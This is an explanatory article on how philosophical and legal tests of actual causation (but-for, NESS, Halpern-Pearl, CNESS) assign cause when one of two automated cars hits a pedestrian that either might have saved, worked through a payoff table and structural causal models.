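# Which of two autonomous vehicles caused a pedestrian collision that either could have prevented

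## The collision and the choices open to each car

When two automated vehicles are near a pedestrian and one hits the pedestrian, it can be true that either vehicle could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The natural method, asking what would have happened had each car acted otherwise, may therefore not identify which one caused the collision. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have developed several tests for such cases. The tests mostly agree about simple accidents but disagree when the outcome depends on a combination of actions.

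Driverless cars from rival operators already get in each other's way. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that in early November 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a driverless Tesla, while a second Waymo pulled up behind the Tesla. The standoff blocked the street but did no further harm. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, used a driving simulator to recreate a type of pedestrian crash identified by the US road-safety regulator. Two cars drive side by side on a three-lane road, and one of them hits a pedestrian standing still ahead. The case below has nearly the same layout, but one of the ways the striking car could avoid the pedestrian works only if the car beside it makes room.

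### Six action profiles

A pedestrian stands in the lane of car A. Car B drives beside A in the next lane. A has time for one move. It can brake, swerve into B's lane, or keep going. B can yield by slowing to open a gap, or it can hold its place. Both cars commit at the same moment, and neither can change its move in response to the other's.

If A brakes, it stops short of the pedestrian. If A swerves, it gets clear only when B has opened the gap; with B still alongside, A cannot leave its lane in time and runs into the pedestrian. If A keeps on, it hits the pedestrian whatever B does. An action profile names one action for each car, A's first, as in (swerve, hold). There are six of them:

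| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A brakes | safe | safe |
| A swerves | safe | **hit** |
| A keeps on | **hit** | **hit** |

The three harmful profiles are (swerve, hold), (keep on, hold) and (keep on, yield). A's bumper touches the pedestrian in all three, but that doesn't settle which car caused the collision. B never touches anyone, yet in the middle row, where A swerves, B's move determines whether the pedestrian is hit.

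The table simplifies the situation by treating the result of each move as certain. Niu and colleagues did the same in their simulations, where a car always reaches the spot it aims for. The table also counts only harm to the pedestrian, so a scrape between the two cars would not turn a safe cell into a harmful one. The entries depend on the geometry of this street, and braking is not always safe elsewhere. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a similar table for a car and a lorry meeting at a yellow light, where the car's braking leads to a collision whatever the lorry driver does.

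In a second version of the case, A's brakes have failed, which removes the top row of the table but changes nothing else. Of the four remaining profiles, the same three are harmful. The only safe one is (swerve, yield), which requires a contribution from both cars.

The description "either could have prevented it" fits a harmful profile if changing either car's action alone would have made the outcome safe. With working brakes, only (swerve, hold) fits. A could have braked, giving (brake, hold), or B could have yielded, giving (swerve, yield), and both of these are safe. The other two harmful cells are in the bottom row of the full table, so changing B's action only leads from one to the other. In the failed-brakes version no profile fits, because A's only alternative to swerving is to keep on, which also ends in a collision if B holds.

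In (swerve, hold), B kept driving in its own lane. The table lists this as an action because B could have yielded, and the outcome in the middle row depends on whether it did. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, treats omissions similarly, giving a separate variable to a halt command that an agent should have sent but didn't. However, *AUDITA* includes only omissions that breach a duty, whereas the table includes B's holding whether or not B had a duty to yield.

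### What "the car" means

"Car A" and "car B" refer to the choices of the two driving systems, not to the companies that built the cars or, strictly speaking, to the physical vehicles. A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 illustrates the distinction. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* relays Waymo's account that an oncoming vehicle struck one stationary Waymo and pushed it into another. The first robotaxi hit the second, but its driving system had chosen only to stay still.

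Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, split an automated vehicle into a planner that sets goals, a controller that turns the goals into steering and speed commands, and the physical vehicle that carries them out. In their example, an overtaking car meets an accelerating one head-on. They grant that a fault could arise in the controller or the mechanics, but focus on the planners. "Choice" here means the planner's output and does not imply a mind. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, similarly counts an action as under an AI system's control if it results from the correct operation of the system's program.

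On this reading, the brake failure is a limit on what A can do rather than one of A's actions. A manufacturer or maintenance crew may well have to answer for the brakes, but that is a separate question about parties other than the two cars. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) considers such parties in its model of an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian, which includes Uber, the carmaker Volvo and the safety driver, all connected with one vehicle.

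### The case as a causal model

"Swerving towards an occupied lane causes collisions" is a claim of general causation, about what tends to happen when cars swerve that way. "A's swerve caused this collision" is a claim of actual causation, and its truth depends on what happened in that one event. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that people usually make claims of actual causation after the event, and that moral and legal judgements rely on them.

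A general claim about what swerving causes can be true when a claim about what it caused in this collision is false, and vice versa. Swerving might prevent far more collisions than it causes and still have caused this one. Statistics about whole fleets are evidence about the general claims. Waymo's figure, which Alvarez repeats, is that its taxis have 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, over 271 million miles. If B were one of those taxis, the figure would be a reason to expect few collisions around B, but an investigator could not use it to determine whether B's holding its place caused this one.

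Most work on actual causation uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had A braked, the pedestrian would have been unharmed." The table here is small enough that a reader can check this statement by looking at another cell. A structural causal model is the standard way to make this procedure exact. It consists of a set of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The definitions here follow *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015).

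For the street scene three main variables are enough. $A$ takes the value brake, swerve or keep on. $B$ takes the value yield or hold. $H$ is 1 if A hits the pedestrian and 0 if not. These are endogenous variables, meaning that equations inside the model determine them. Two more variables, $U_A$ and $U_B$, stand for whatever led each driving system to its move: sensor readings, software, the state of the road. They are exogenous, which is to say that the model takes their values as given and does not explain them. To keep things short, let the value of $U_A$ simply be the move that those factors lead A to make, and likewise for B. The equations are

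$$A = U_A \qquad\qquad B = U_B$$

$$H = 1 \ \text{ if } A = \text{keep on, or if } A = \text{swerve and } B = \text{hold; otherwise } H = 0.$$

The last line restates the table. Its equals sign has a direction, as in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the value of the left. The cars' moves determine whether A hits the pedestrian, but the collision does not determine the moves.

A context is a setting of the exogenous variables, which determines which of the possible sequences of events took place. In the context $U_A = \text{swerve}$, $U_B = \text{hold}$, the equations give $A = \text{swerve}$, then $B = \text{hold}$, then $H = 1$. Because no variable feeds back into itself, each context has exactly one solution. *Designing Accountable Systems* notes that engineers can use a model before any crash to see who would be accountable for what, but that to use it after a crash they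 need sensors and logs that recorded what happened, so they can set the context correctly.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream follow. Take the context just given and suppose that A had braked. It will not do to write $A = \text{brake}$ next to the existing equations, because $A = U_A$ still makes $A$ equal to swerve and the two lines contradict each other. So strike out $A = U_A$ and put $A = \text{brake}$ in its place. The equation for $B$ is untouched, and since $U_B$ is still hold, $B$ is still hold. Now work out $H$. $A$ is not keep on, so the first condition fails. $A$ is not swerve, so the second fails as well, even though $B = \text{hold}$. Hence $H = 0$, and the pedestrian is safe. In Halpern's notation, with $M$ for the model and $\vec{u}$ for the context,

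$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [A \leftarrow \text{brake}]\,(H = 0).$$

In words: in this model and this context, if $A$ were set to brake, $H$ would be 0.

In the basic case, B does not react to A, so intervening on A's move leaves $B$ unchanged. The intervention changes A's move and what comes after it, but nothing that came before. Philosophers say that counterfactuals do not backtrack, and Hitchcock shows how replacing an equation enforces this rule. By contrast, an observer who merely learned that A had braked might infer that visibility was better than first reported, and so that B's system probably saw the pedestrian too and yielded. If B's software watched A and reacted, the equation for $B$ would have to include $A$, and the same intervention could then change B's move as well.

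In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) treat the values of an agent's variable as the actions open to it, and an intervention on that variable as a decision by the agent. The failed-brakes version therefore reduces the range of $A$ from three values to two and leaves every equation unchanged.

For two cars that each act once, the equations hold no more information than the table. They are more useful for longer chains, where one move affects another before either affects the pedestrian. They also show how much depends on the choice of variables. Halpern's example of an actual-causation claim is that a car's faulty brakes, not the heavy rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused an accident. The model above cannot represent that claim about A, because the brakes appear only as a restriction on A's options. Testing the claim would require a variable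 for the brakes. The pedestrian would also need a variable, since standing somewhere else would have kept them safe too. A model with variables for only the two cars can be used to compare them, but not to show that nothing else was a cause. Hitchcock considers it an open question what makes one model the right one for a given story.

### Cause, share, fault and payment

When people ask who was "responsible" for a collision, they may be asking at least four questions: whether the car's action was a cause of the harm, how large its share was, whether the car was at fault, and who pays. According to Kerkhove and colleagues, researchers who work with causal models call agents responsible for an outcome if they caused it, while those who work with game-like models call a group responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome.

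Knowing that two actions both caused a harm does not settle how to divide it between them, and the division may depend on more than how the two cars behaved. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two automated vehicles that approach a junction in snow and collide. Both follow the same strategy, with the same chance of not braking, but only one could have avoided the collision entirely. The paper considers it reasonable to assign that vehicle more of the responsibility. Howard and Kunze leave shares aside because, they note, the proportions in law depend on the order of the actions and the jurisdiction, among other things.

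Fault means breach of a duty or standard of care, and a party can cause a collision without being at fault. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The human driver was cited for following too closely. Had the Waymo driven on, the car behind would presumably not have hit it, so its stopping was arguably one of the causes, but a careful driver would also have stopped. A party can also be at fault without causing the collision. Suppose a traffic rule required B to open a gap, and B held its place while A kept on. B broke the rule, but according to the table, A would have hit the pedestrian even if B had obeyed it. Niu and colleagues make the same distinction for their own measure, which covers harm from erroneous decisions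 but excludes the law and the conventions of the road.

Someone who took no part in an event can still have to pay for the damage. In Hitchcock's example, a child breaks a window with a stone, and the parents pay for the glass even though the child caused the damage. A driving system has no money, so after a collision like this one someone else always pays, whether an owner, an operator, a manufacturer or an insurer.

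## The but-for test with the other car's choice held fixed

Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin by asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did. Legal philosopher Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test in criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Moore says the test is appealing because people who assign responsibility care whether someone's act made a difference.

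With two cars, the test needs a rule about the car whose move is not in question. The rule is to leave that move as it was. The model of the street scene already works this way, since an intervention on A's move leaves B's alone. Write $H(a, b)$ for the outcome when A does $a$ and B does $b$, and $S_A$ for the set of moves open to A. Then A's move $a$ is a but-for cause of the collision in the profile $(a, b)$ if

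$$H(a, b) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(a', b) = 0 \ \text{ for at least one } a' \text{ in } S_A.$$

In words, A hit the pedestrian, and some other move by A would have avoided this with B's move unchanged. For B, we hold $a$ fixed and check whether some $b'$ in $S_B$ gives $H(a, b') = 0$.

### The six verdicts

When the brakes work, (swerve, hold) is the only harmful profile that either car could have made safe on its own, A by braking or B by yielding. A's swerving and B's holding its place are therefore both but-for causes. If A had kept going instead of swerving, it would still have hit the pedestrian, but the definition requires only one safe alternative.

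If A's brakes have failed, A has no safe alternative while B holds. A's swerve is then no longer a but-for cause, which leaves B's holding its place as the only one. Here are the substitutions for all six harmful cases:

| A's brakes | What happened | Change only A's move | Change only B's move | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | (brake, hold): safe; (keep on, hold): hit | (swerve, yield): safe | **A and B** |
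| work | (keep on, hold) | (brake, hold): safe; (swerve, hold): hit | (keep on, yield): hit | **A** |
| work | (keep on, yield) | (brake, yield): safe; (swerve, yield): safe | (keep on, hold): hit | **A** |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | (keep on, hold): hit | (swerve, yield): safe | **B** |
| failed | (keep on, hold) | (swerve, hold): hit | (keep on, yield): hit | **neither** |
| failed | (keep on, yield) | (swerve, yield): safe | (keep on, hold): hit | **A** |

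B holds its place in four of the six rows. That choice is a but-for cause in the two rows where A swerves, but not in the two where A keeps on. B's sensor readings, code and output could have been the same in all four. An investigator with only B's logs could not tell whether B was a but-for cause, because the answer depends on what A did.

Once the brakes have failed, whether A's choice is a but-for cause depends on B in the same way. A keeps on in both of the last two rows. When B holds, A's keeping on makes no difference, because swerving would also have ended in a collision. When B yields, it leaves a gap that A could have used, so A's keeping on is the only but-for cause.

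In the first row, A's swerve and B's holding its place both caused the collision. The two verdicts are consistent because they rest on separate true statements: "Had A braked, the pedestrian would have been safe" and "Had B yielded, the pedestrian would have been safe". Howard and Kunze apply the same test to their head-on collision and find that the actions of both cars were necessary for it. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, call such pairs conjunctive causes. In their example, a neuron fires only if two others stimulate it, and they count each of the two as a cause of its firing.

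The puzzle arises if one thinks of causation as a fixed quantity, so that any share assigned to B must be taken from A. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in an essay also called *Causation in the Law*, calls this the "displacement" view and suggests that it tempts lawyers because damages are a finite sum, which makes it natural to suppose that the causal contributions behind them are finite too. Gardner's counterexample is a hired killer, whose contribution to the death seems to be exactly what it would have been if the killer had acted without being hired. Likewise, A's operator cannot rule out A's swerve as a cause by showing that B could have yielded. In the six rows, from top to bottom, the number of but-for causes is two, one, one, one, none and one.

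The row with no but-for cause is a serious problem for the test. Andreas and Günther give the example of a prisoner whom two soldiers shoot at the same moment, each shot being fatal. The prisoner would have died without the first shot and would have died without the second, so neither is a but-for cause, yet hardly anyone would call the death uncaused. According to Gardner's essay, the but-for question serves the law well as an everyday practical test, much as a pattern of spots helps a doctor diagnose an illness, but these false negatives make it fail as a definition of causation. "Not a but-for cause" is therefore a weaker finding than "not a cause", and the NESS test and the HP definition are attempts to capture the causes that the but-for test misses.

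Positive verdicts have much wider support. According to Andreas and Günther, most philosophers who analyse causation through counterfactuals accept that an event is a cause of any distinct event that would not have happened without it. Someone could still challenge a positive verdict about these two cars over the list of alternatives, the treatment of B's failure to yield as a cause, or the fact that B never touched the pedestrian.

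### A driver whose alternative would not have helped

*Designing Accountable Systems* applies the same kind of substitution to a real fatal crash. In 2018, a test car running Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Arizona. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time. The parties soon made counterfactual arguments. Volvo, which built the chassis, said its own collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash, but Uber had turned it off.

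The paper's model is much simpler than the event. Each variable is either true or false. $U$, $V$ and $D$ stand for interventions by Uber, Volvo and the driver. $S$ is true if the software tries to change the car's path, and $E$ is true if Volvo's emergency brake does. $T$ is true if the car takes evasive action, and $P$ is true if it hits the pedestrian. In the first of three designs, the driver can take over at any time. As long as Uber does not intervene, the equations come to this, with $\lor$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not":

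$$S = U \qquad E = V \qquad T = S \lor E \lor D \qquad P = \neg T$$

If nobody intervenes, $U$, $V$ and $D$ are all false. Then $S$, $E$ and $T$ are false and $P$ is true, so the car hits the pedestrian. Changing $D$ alone to true makes $T$ true and $P$ false, so the driver's inaction is a but-for cause. Changing $V$ alone or $U$ alone would also have prevented the crash, although in the full model an intervention by Uber switches off Volvo's brake. Each party's inaction is therefore a but-for cause.

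In another of the designs, the driver has no influence on the car, and the equation for its path becomes $T = S \lor E$. Making the same change to $D$ leaves $S$ and $E$ false, so $T$ is false and the car still hits the pedestrian. The driver is no longer a possible cause. Because the paper treats causation as a requirement for accountability, it concludes that the driver is not accountable for the crash either.

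B is not a cause in (keep on, hold) for a similar reason. It had another move available, but that move would have changed nothing. However, the car's design rules out the driver in every crash, whatever Uber and Volvo do, whereas A's choice rules out B only on this one occasion. If A had swerved, B would have been a cause.

### Which alternatives count

With true-or-false variables, each party has only one alternative to what it did. *Designing Accountable Systems* concedes in a footnote that defining this alternative will be tricky in the real world. The table above shows that the test's result can depend on it. The profile (swerve, hold) appears twice and ends in the same collision both times, but A's swerve is a but-for cause only in the first case, because only then could A have braked.

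Adding moves to the list can create but-for causes but never remove them, because the definition requires only one safe alternative and a longer list keeps every alternative already on it. If A, with its brakes gone, could also have mounted an empty pavement on the far side from B, then A becomes a cause in both of the failed-brakes cases where B holds. If B could have cut across in front of A and taken the impact itself, then B becomes a cause even when A keeps on. With enough added moves, almost anyone on the street could become a but-for cause, so somebody has to decide which moves belong on the list.

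Moore's entry illustrates the difficulty with a sailor who drowns after someone has negligently destroyed a life preserver. Asking what would have happened without that act requires imagining an alternative, which could be that the life preserver was intact or that heavy seas had already destroyed it. Gardner's essay makes a similar point about a stabbing, where the alternative could be no stab, a gentler stab, or the same stab a moment later. It suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether some acts were causes.

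"Had A not swerved" is ambiguous in this way when the brakes work, because A could have braked, which was safe, or kept on, which was not. The definition requires only that at least one alternative was safe. A stricter rule would consider only the move A's planner would have chosen if swerving had been ruled out. Engineers might be able to identify that move by rerunning the planner without the option to swerve. But if the planner's second choice was to keep on, this rule would perversely not count the swerve as a cause, because A's software ranked two bad moves above a good one. Since the dispute is over what each car *could* have done, requiring "at least one" safe alternative is the better reading.

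The test also needs a limit on which moves to list for each car. For an automated car, a natural limit is any move that the planner could have selected and the vehicle could have completed in time. The three moves listed for A and the two for B are meant to fit this limit. *Designing Accountable Systems* uses a narrower comparison to define responsibility, as distinct from causation. Under its definition, an entity is responsible for an outcome that would not have happened had the entity acted *normally*. If it is normal for A to brake and for B to stay in its lane at a steady speed, then in (swerve, hold) A meets this condition and B does not. But deciding what is normal driving requires a standard of conduct, so this comparison is already partly about fault.

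How to describe the harm is a similar choice. With failed brakes, A would have hit the pedestrian whether it swerved or kept on, so its swerve is not a but-for cause. But the two impacts would have differed. If A had kept on, it might have hit the pedestrian more squarely and a fraction of a second earlier. If the outcome to be explained is the impact at the exact angle and moment it occurred, A's swerve was necessary for it. Moore reports that the official commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, describes harms in this fine-grained way to deal with cases like the two soldiers. The objection is that, with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. At the other extreme, the variable $H$ records only whether A hit the pedestrian. Explaining why the pedestrian died, when a glancing blow would have broken a leg, would require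 a variable for the severity of the injury.

### B's failure to yield

On one description, B contributed to the collision in (swerve, hold) by not opening a gap. But counting omissions as causes risks admitting far too many of them. Suppose a van driver parked nearby could have prevented the collision by sounding the horn in time for the pedestrian to jump clear. The driver's not sounding it would then count as a cause too. Hall (2004) observes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that if dependence is enough for causation, the causes of his typing include the fact that no meteorite struck his house and the fact that the President did not walk in and interrupt him. Moore's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which on this view happened partly because no Martian spaceships came to its aid.

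One response is to accept all of this. Hall describes an "egalitarian" sense of cause in which a full list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood along with the lightning. People leave out the oxygen because it isn't salient, but it is still a cause. In this sense the van driver's silence was also a cause of the collision, though not a salient one. The position is consistent, but it makes "B was a cause" a very weak finding, since B's operator can reply that the same was true of many others on the street.

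Some further criterion must then separate the causes that matter from the rest. Gardner's essay discusses the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who proposed that people who ask for a cause are looking for a departure from the normal course of things. Oxygen, for example, explains a fire only in a room that was supposed to be free of it. By that standard, a car that simply keeps its lane and speed would be a background condition rather than a cause, unless other road users had reason to expect it to make room. Another option is to count only omissions that breach a duty, as *AUDITA* does. According to Moore, the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, except on people who have a special status, have undertaken to help or created the danger. Both proposals would exclude the van driver and, depending on the rules of the road, might also exclude B.

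Moore goes further and denies that omissions cause anything. His reason, quoted in Gardner's essay, is that omissions are "no things at all". Gardner replies that this is a narrow view of what can be a cause. Lawyers deal in facts, and it is as much a fact about the collision that B left no gap as that A swerved.

B also differs from the van driver in a way that does not depend on duties or on what was normal. Without the van and its driver, A would still have hit the pedestrian, but without B, A's swerve would have succeeded because the next lane would have been empty. The van driver could have helped only by adding something, whereas B was driving beside A and filling the space that A needed, so "holding its place" describes more than an absence. This distinction excludes most of the unwanted causes, since the bystanders, meteorites and Martians are like the van driver in this respect.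 It doesn't show that B did anything wrong, because a cyclist riding lawfully in that lane would also have been in the way.

### Blocking an escape

A hit the pedestrian. B's only contribution was to be in A's way, which blocked a manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision. Philosophers call this double prevention, in which one thing prevents a second from preventing a third. Moore's example is a person who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Whether double prevention is a form of causation is among the most disputed questions in the field, and the verdicts that B was a cause are correct only if it is.

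In Hall's version, Suzy is flying to bomb a target. Far away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. Without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing, so the shot passes the but-for test. But Suzy never knows about it, and nothing physical connects it to her flight. The people Hall asked disagreed about whether Billy helped cause the bombing.

Hall argues that a "yes" conflicts with three principles that seem true of ordinary causes. The first, locality, is that an unbroken chain of events through space and time connects a cause to its effect. No such chain runs from Billy's shot to the bombing.

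Under the second, intrinsicness, whether one event causes another depends on the process between them and the laws of nature, not on what else is around. Adding a motorcyclist behind B to the street scene produces a violation. Suppose the motorcyclist would have ridden into the gap as soon as B opened it, so that A would have hit the pedestrian anyway. Then the collision no longer depends on B's holding its place, even though B, A and the pedestrian all did exactly what they did before and the motorcyclist, with no gap to enter, did nothing unusual.

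The third principle is transitivity, that a cause of a cause is a cause of the final effect. In Hall's example, Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips over a root and fails. The window would have survived if he hadn't tripped, and he wouldn't have tripped if he hadn't set out to save it. If dependence is enough for causation and causation is transitive, then Billy's attempt to save the window was a cause of its breaking.

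Hall concludes that "cause" covers two different relations, dependence and production. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other, and omissions and double preventions can be causes in this sense. One event *produces* another if it helps to bring the other about, and the three principles hold only for production. Hall is confident of the distinction but calls his own analysis of production speculative. Under this distinction, the collision in (swerve, hold) depended on B's holding its place but was not produced by it.

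In the failed-brakes version, B is the only cause of (swerve, hold) on the but-for test, but not a cause at all on the production view. On the production view, the forward motion of A's vehicle produced the collision. That motion began before either car made its move, and A's choice to swerve added nothing to it. So the production view doesn't make A's driving system the cause instead of B's, and it is little help in assessing either system's choice. Dependence is more informative for comparing the choices, however one defines "cause".

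Moore goes further than Hall and holds that double prevention is never causation, as Skow (2022) reports in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*. Moore still allows for responsibility in such cases, but bases it on counterfactual dependence. The standard counterexample is a gun described by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in which a small catch holds back a spring and pulling the trigger moves the catch away. Pulling the trigger prevents the catch from preventing the spring from uncoiling, so every shooting with such a gun is a double prevention. Moore admits that shooting someone through the heart looks as bad as stabbing them there. He introduces a category of "near-causes" to allow for this, but Skow notes that Moore is unable to define it. *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law* (Alexander 2011) also argues that Moore's use of dependence in place of causation for omissions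 and preventions leads to counterintuitive results.

Skow's own solution is to divide the cases by whether the preventer has already begun to hold the process back. If it has, an act that removes it is a cause of what follows. This covers the trigger, and also a person who shoves away one of two pillars propping each other up. An act that stops a would-be preventer before it has begun to hold anything back is not a cause. Skow puts a real case in this second group. A judge named Tally learned that a telegram was on its way to warn a man that killers were coming for him, and sent another telling the operator not to deliver it. The killers found the man and shot him. When Tally intervened, the warning had not yet begun to hold the killers back.

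A's swerve is like that telegram. A had begun to steer, but the manoeuvre had not yet kept it from the pedestrian, so by Skow's account B is not a cause. B would be a cause if it had shoved A back after A had already moved clear into the next lane. This distinction is not easy to apply, though. Moore's encyclopedia entry uses "interrupting", Skow's term for the causal kind, for cases like that of the lifeguard. But a lifeguard still on the beach has not begun to keep the swimmer afloat, so on Skow's definition, stopping that lifeguard would be non-causal, as with Tally's telegram.

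The verdict on B may also depend on how it kept A in its lane, which the case doesn't specify. If the cars touched and B pushed A back towards the pedestrian, then B exerted a force on the car that hit the pedestrian. An unbroken physical chain would connect B to the injury, and there would be a good case that B helped produce it. If A stopped steering towards B just before contact, there was no push. Contact might leave only some scraped paint, and B's choice and the pedestrian's injury could be the same in both versions.

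Some philosophers see no need to pick one relation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that a theory of causation should describe the many ways events can be connected rather than look for a single one that deserves the name. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main theories and finds that none fully reduces causation to something else, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts of it. On this approach, "the collision depended on B's choice, but B did not produce it" is a complete answer. The approach also explains how the two operators could keep disagreeing without either being wrong about the facts. B's operator says that B did not cause the collision, meaning that B did not produce it, and A's operator says that B did cause it, meaning that the pedestrian would have been safe if B had yielded.

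## When neither car alone could have prevented the harm

In one case, A's brakes have failed, A does not swerve and B does not yield. Neither car is a cause under the but-for test, because neither alone could have prevented the harm. Yet the pedestrian would have been safe if A had swerved and B had yielded.

With braking off the list, the equation for the collision becomes simpler:

$$H = 1 \ \text{ if } A = \text{keep on or } B = \text{hold; otherwise } H = 0.$$

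Each car's move is enough for the harm whatever the other car does. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Examples include the two soldiers who shoot a prisoner and Beckers's two assassins, whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Hitchcock writes that when two stones hit a window together, most people judge both throws to be causes of its breaking, but adds in a footnote that they may instead be parts of a joint cause. The definitions meant to improve on the but-for test differ in the same way, since some count each car's move as a cause and another counts only the two moves together.

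### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", in the 1980s. Under this test, an act is a cause of the harm if it belongs to a group of actual conditions that together guaranteed the harm, and that would not have guaranteed it without the act. An act can therefore be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it.

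Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, put this into the language of causal models. A set of variable settings is *sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. Then $X = x$ is a direct NESS cause of $Y = y$ if there is a set of other settings $W = w$, possibly empty, such that:

1. $X = x$, $W = w$ and $Y = y$ all actually hold;
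2. $X = x$ and $W = w$ together are sufficient for $Y = y$;
3. $W = w$ without $X = x$ is not sufficient for $Y = y$.

For A's keeping on, let $W$ be empty.

1. A did keep on, and it hit the pedestrian.
2. Keeping on is sufficient, because A hits the pedestrian whether B yields or holds.
3. The empty set is not sufficient, because (swerve, yield) is safe.

For B's holding its place, let $W$ be empty again.

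1. B did hold, and A hit the pedestrian.
2. Holding is sufficient, because A hits the pedestrian whether it swerves or keeps on.
3. The empty set is still not sufficient.

Both moves are therefore NESS causes. Wright calls this "weak" necessity. A's move has to be necessary to one sufficient set, even if another set, containing only B's move, would have been sufficient without it. The but-for test requires "strong" necessity, which A's move lacks because of B's move.

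The full NESS definition also allows chains of causes. If one event is a direct NESS cause of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a NESS cause of the third. In a model with only $A$, $B$ and $H$, every NESS cause is direct.

### The HP definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the first version of their definition in 2001 and an update in 2005. The version used here is Halpern's simplification of 2015. It allows a cause to consist of several settings at once, written $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$, and has three conditions:

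- **AC1.** $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables $\vec{W}$, possibly empty, and an alternative setting $\vec{x}'$, such that the outcome does not happen if $\vec{X}$ is changed to $\vec{x}'$ while $\vec{W}$ is frozen at its actual values $\vec{w}$:

$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}',\ \vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}]\,(H = 0).$$

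- **AC3.** $\vec{X}$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

A's keeping on, taken by itself, satisfies AC1 but fails AC2. A's only alternative is to swerve, and if A swerves while B holds, there is still a collision. Freezing $B$ at its actual value changes nothing, since $B$ would stay at hold anyway. B's holding fails AC2 in the same way, because A keeps on whether or not $A$ is frozen.

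The two moves together satisfy AC1. They also satisfy AC2, because with $\vec{W}$ empty, setting $A$ to swerve and $B$ to yield changes $H$ to 0. AC3 holds because neither move met AC2 on its own. The cause of the collision is therefore the pair "A kept on and B held", and Halpern calls each move *part* of a cause.

The two older versions count each car's move as a cause by itself. They let the analyst suppose, within limits, that other variables had values they did not have. If B had yielded, the outcome would have depended on A, so A's failure to yield is a cause. By the same reasoning, B's failure to yield is also a cause. The 2015 version lets the analyst hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition now separates harms that needed both contributions from harms for which either was enough. The drawback is that it no longer identifies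 either car's move as a cause by itself.

### The CNESS definition

Beckers's own proposal keeps the NESS test but adds a condition that the act made a difference. It refers to paths. An act NESS-causes an outcome *along a path* if the variables on that path form a chain of direct NESS causes from the act to the outcome. Then $X = x$ is a CNESS cause of $Y = y$ if:

1. $X = x$ NESS-causes $Y = y$ along some path $p$;
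2. there is an alternative $x'$ such that, had $X$ been $x'$, it would not have NESS-caused $Y = y$ along $p$ or along any path that uses only variables in $p$.

A's keeping on meets the first condition along the path from $A$ straight to $H$. It also meets the second. If A had swerved, it would still have hit the pedestrian, but the swerve would not have been a NESS cause of the collision. The swerve is not sufficient by itself, and once B's holding is added to the set, that is sufficient without the swerve. A's keeping on is therefore a CNESS cause.

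If B had yielded, A would still have kept on and hit the pedestrian, but B's yielding would have contributed nothing to any sufficient set. B's holding is therefore also a CNESS cause.

The second condition therefore requires less than its name suggests. If either car alone had moved differently, A would still have hit the pedestrian, but that car's move would not have been among the things that guaranteed the collision.

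### The same definitions with working brakes

When A can brake, the moves in (swerve, hold) are sufficient for the collision only together. B's holding is not sufficient alone because A could have braked, and A's swerving is not sufficient alone because B could have yielded. Each move is therefore a necessary element of the sufficient set, which makes it a NESS cause. Under the HP definition, changing either $A$ to brake or $B$ to yield satisfies AC2 without changing the other car's move, so each move is a separate cause and AC3 excludes the pair. Both moves also qualify as causes under CNESS, because each is a NESS cause and its alternative would have prevented the collision.

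In (keep on, hold), A's move is sufficient for the harm by itself, and braking would have prevented it, so A's move is a cause on all three definitions. B's move is not a cause on any of them. Holding is no longer sufficient alone, now that A can brake. The two moves are sufficient together, but A's move is sufficient without B's. B's move is therefore not a NESS cause, and a move that fails NESS also fails CNESS. On the HP definition, changing $B$ alone would not prevent the harm, and the pair is not minimal because A's move is already a cause.

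The other rows follow in the same way:

| A's brakes | What happened | But-for | NESS | HP | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | A and B | A and B | A and B, separately | A and B |
| work | (keep on, hold) | A | A | A | A |
| work | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A | A |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | B | B | B | B |
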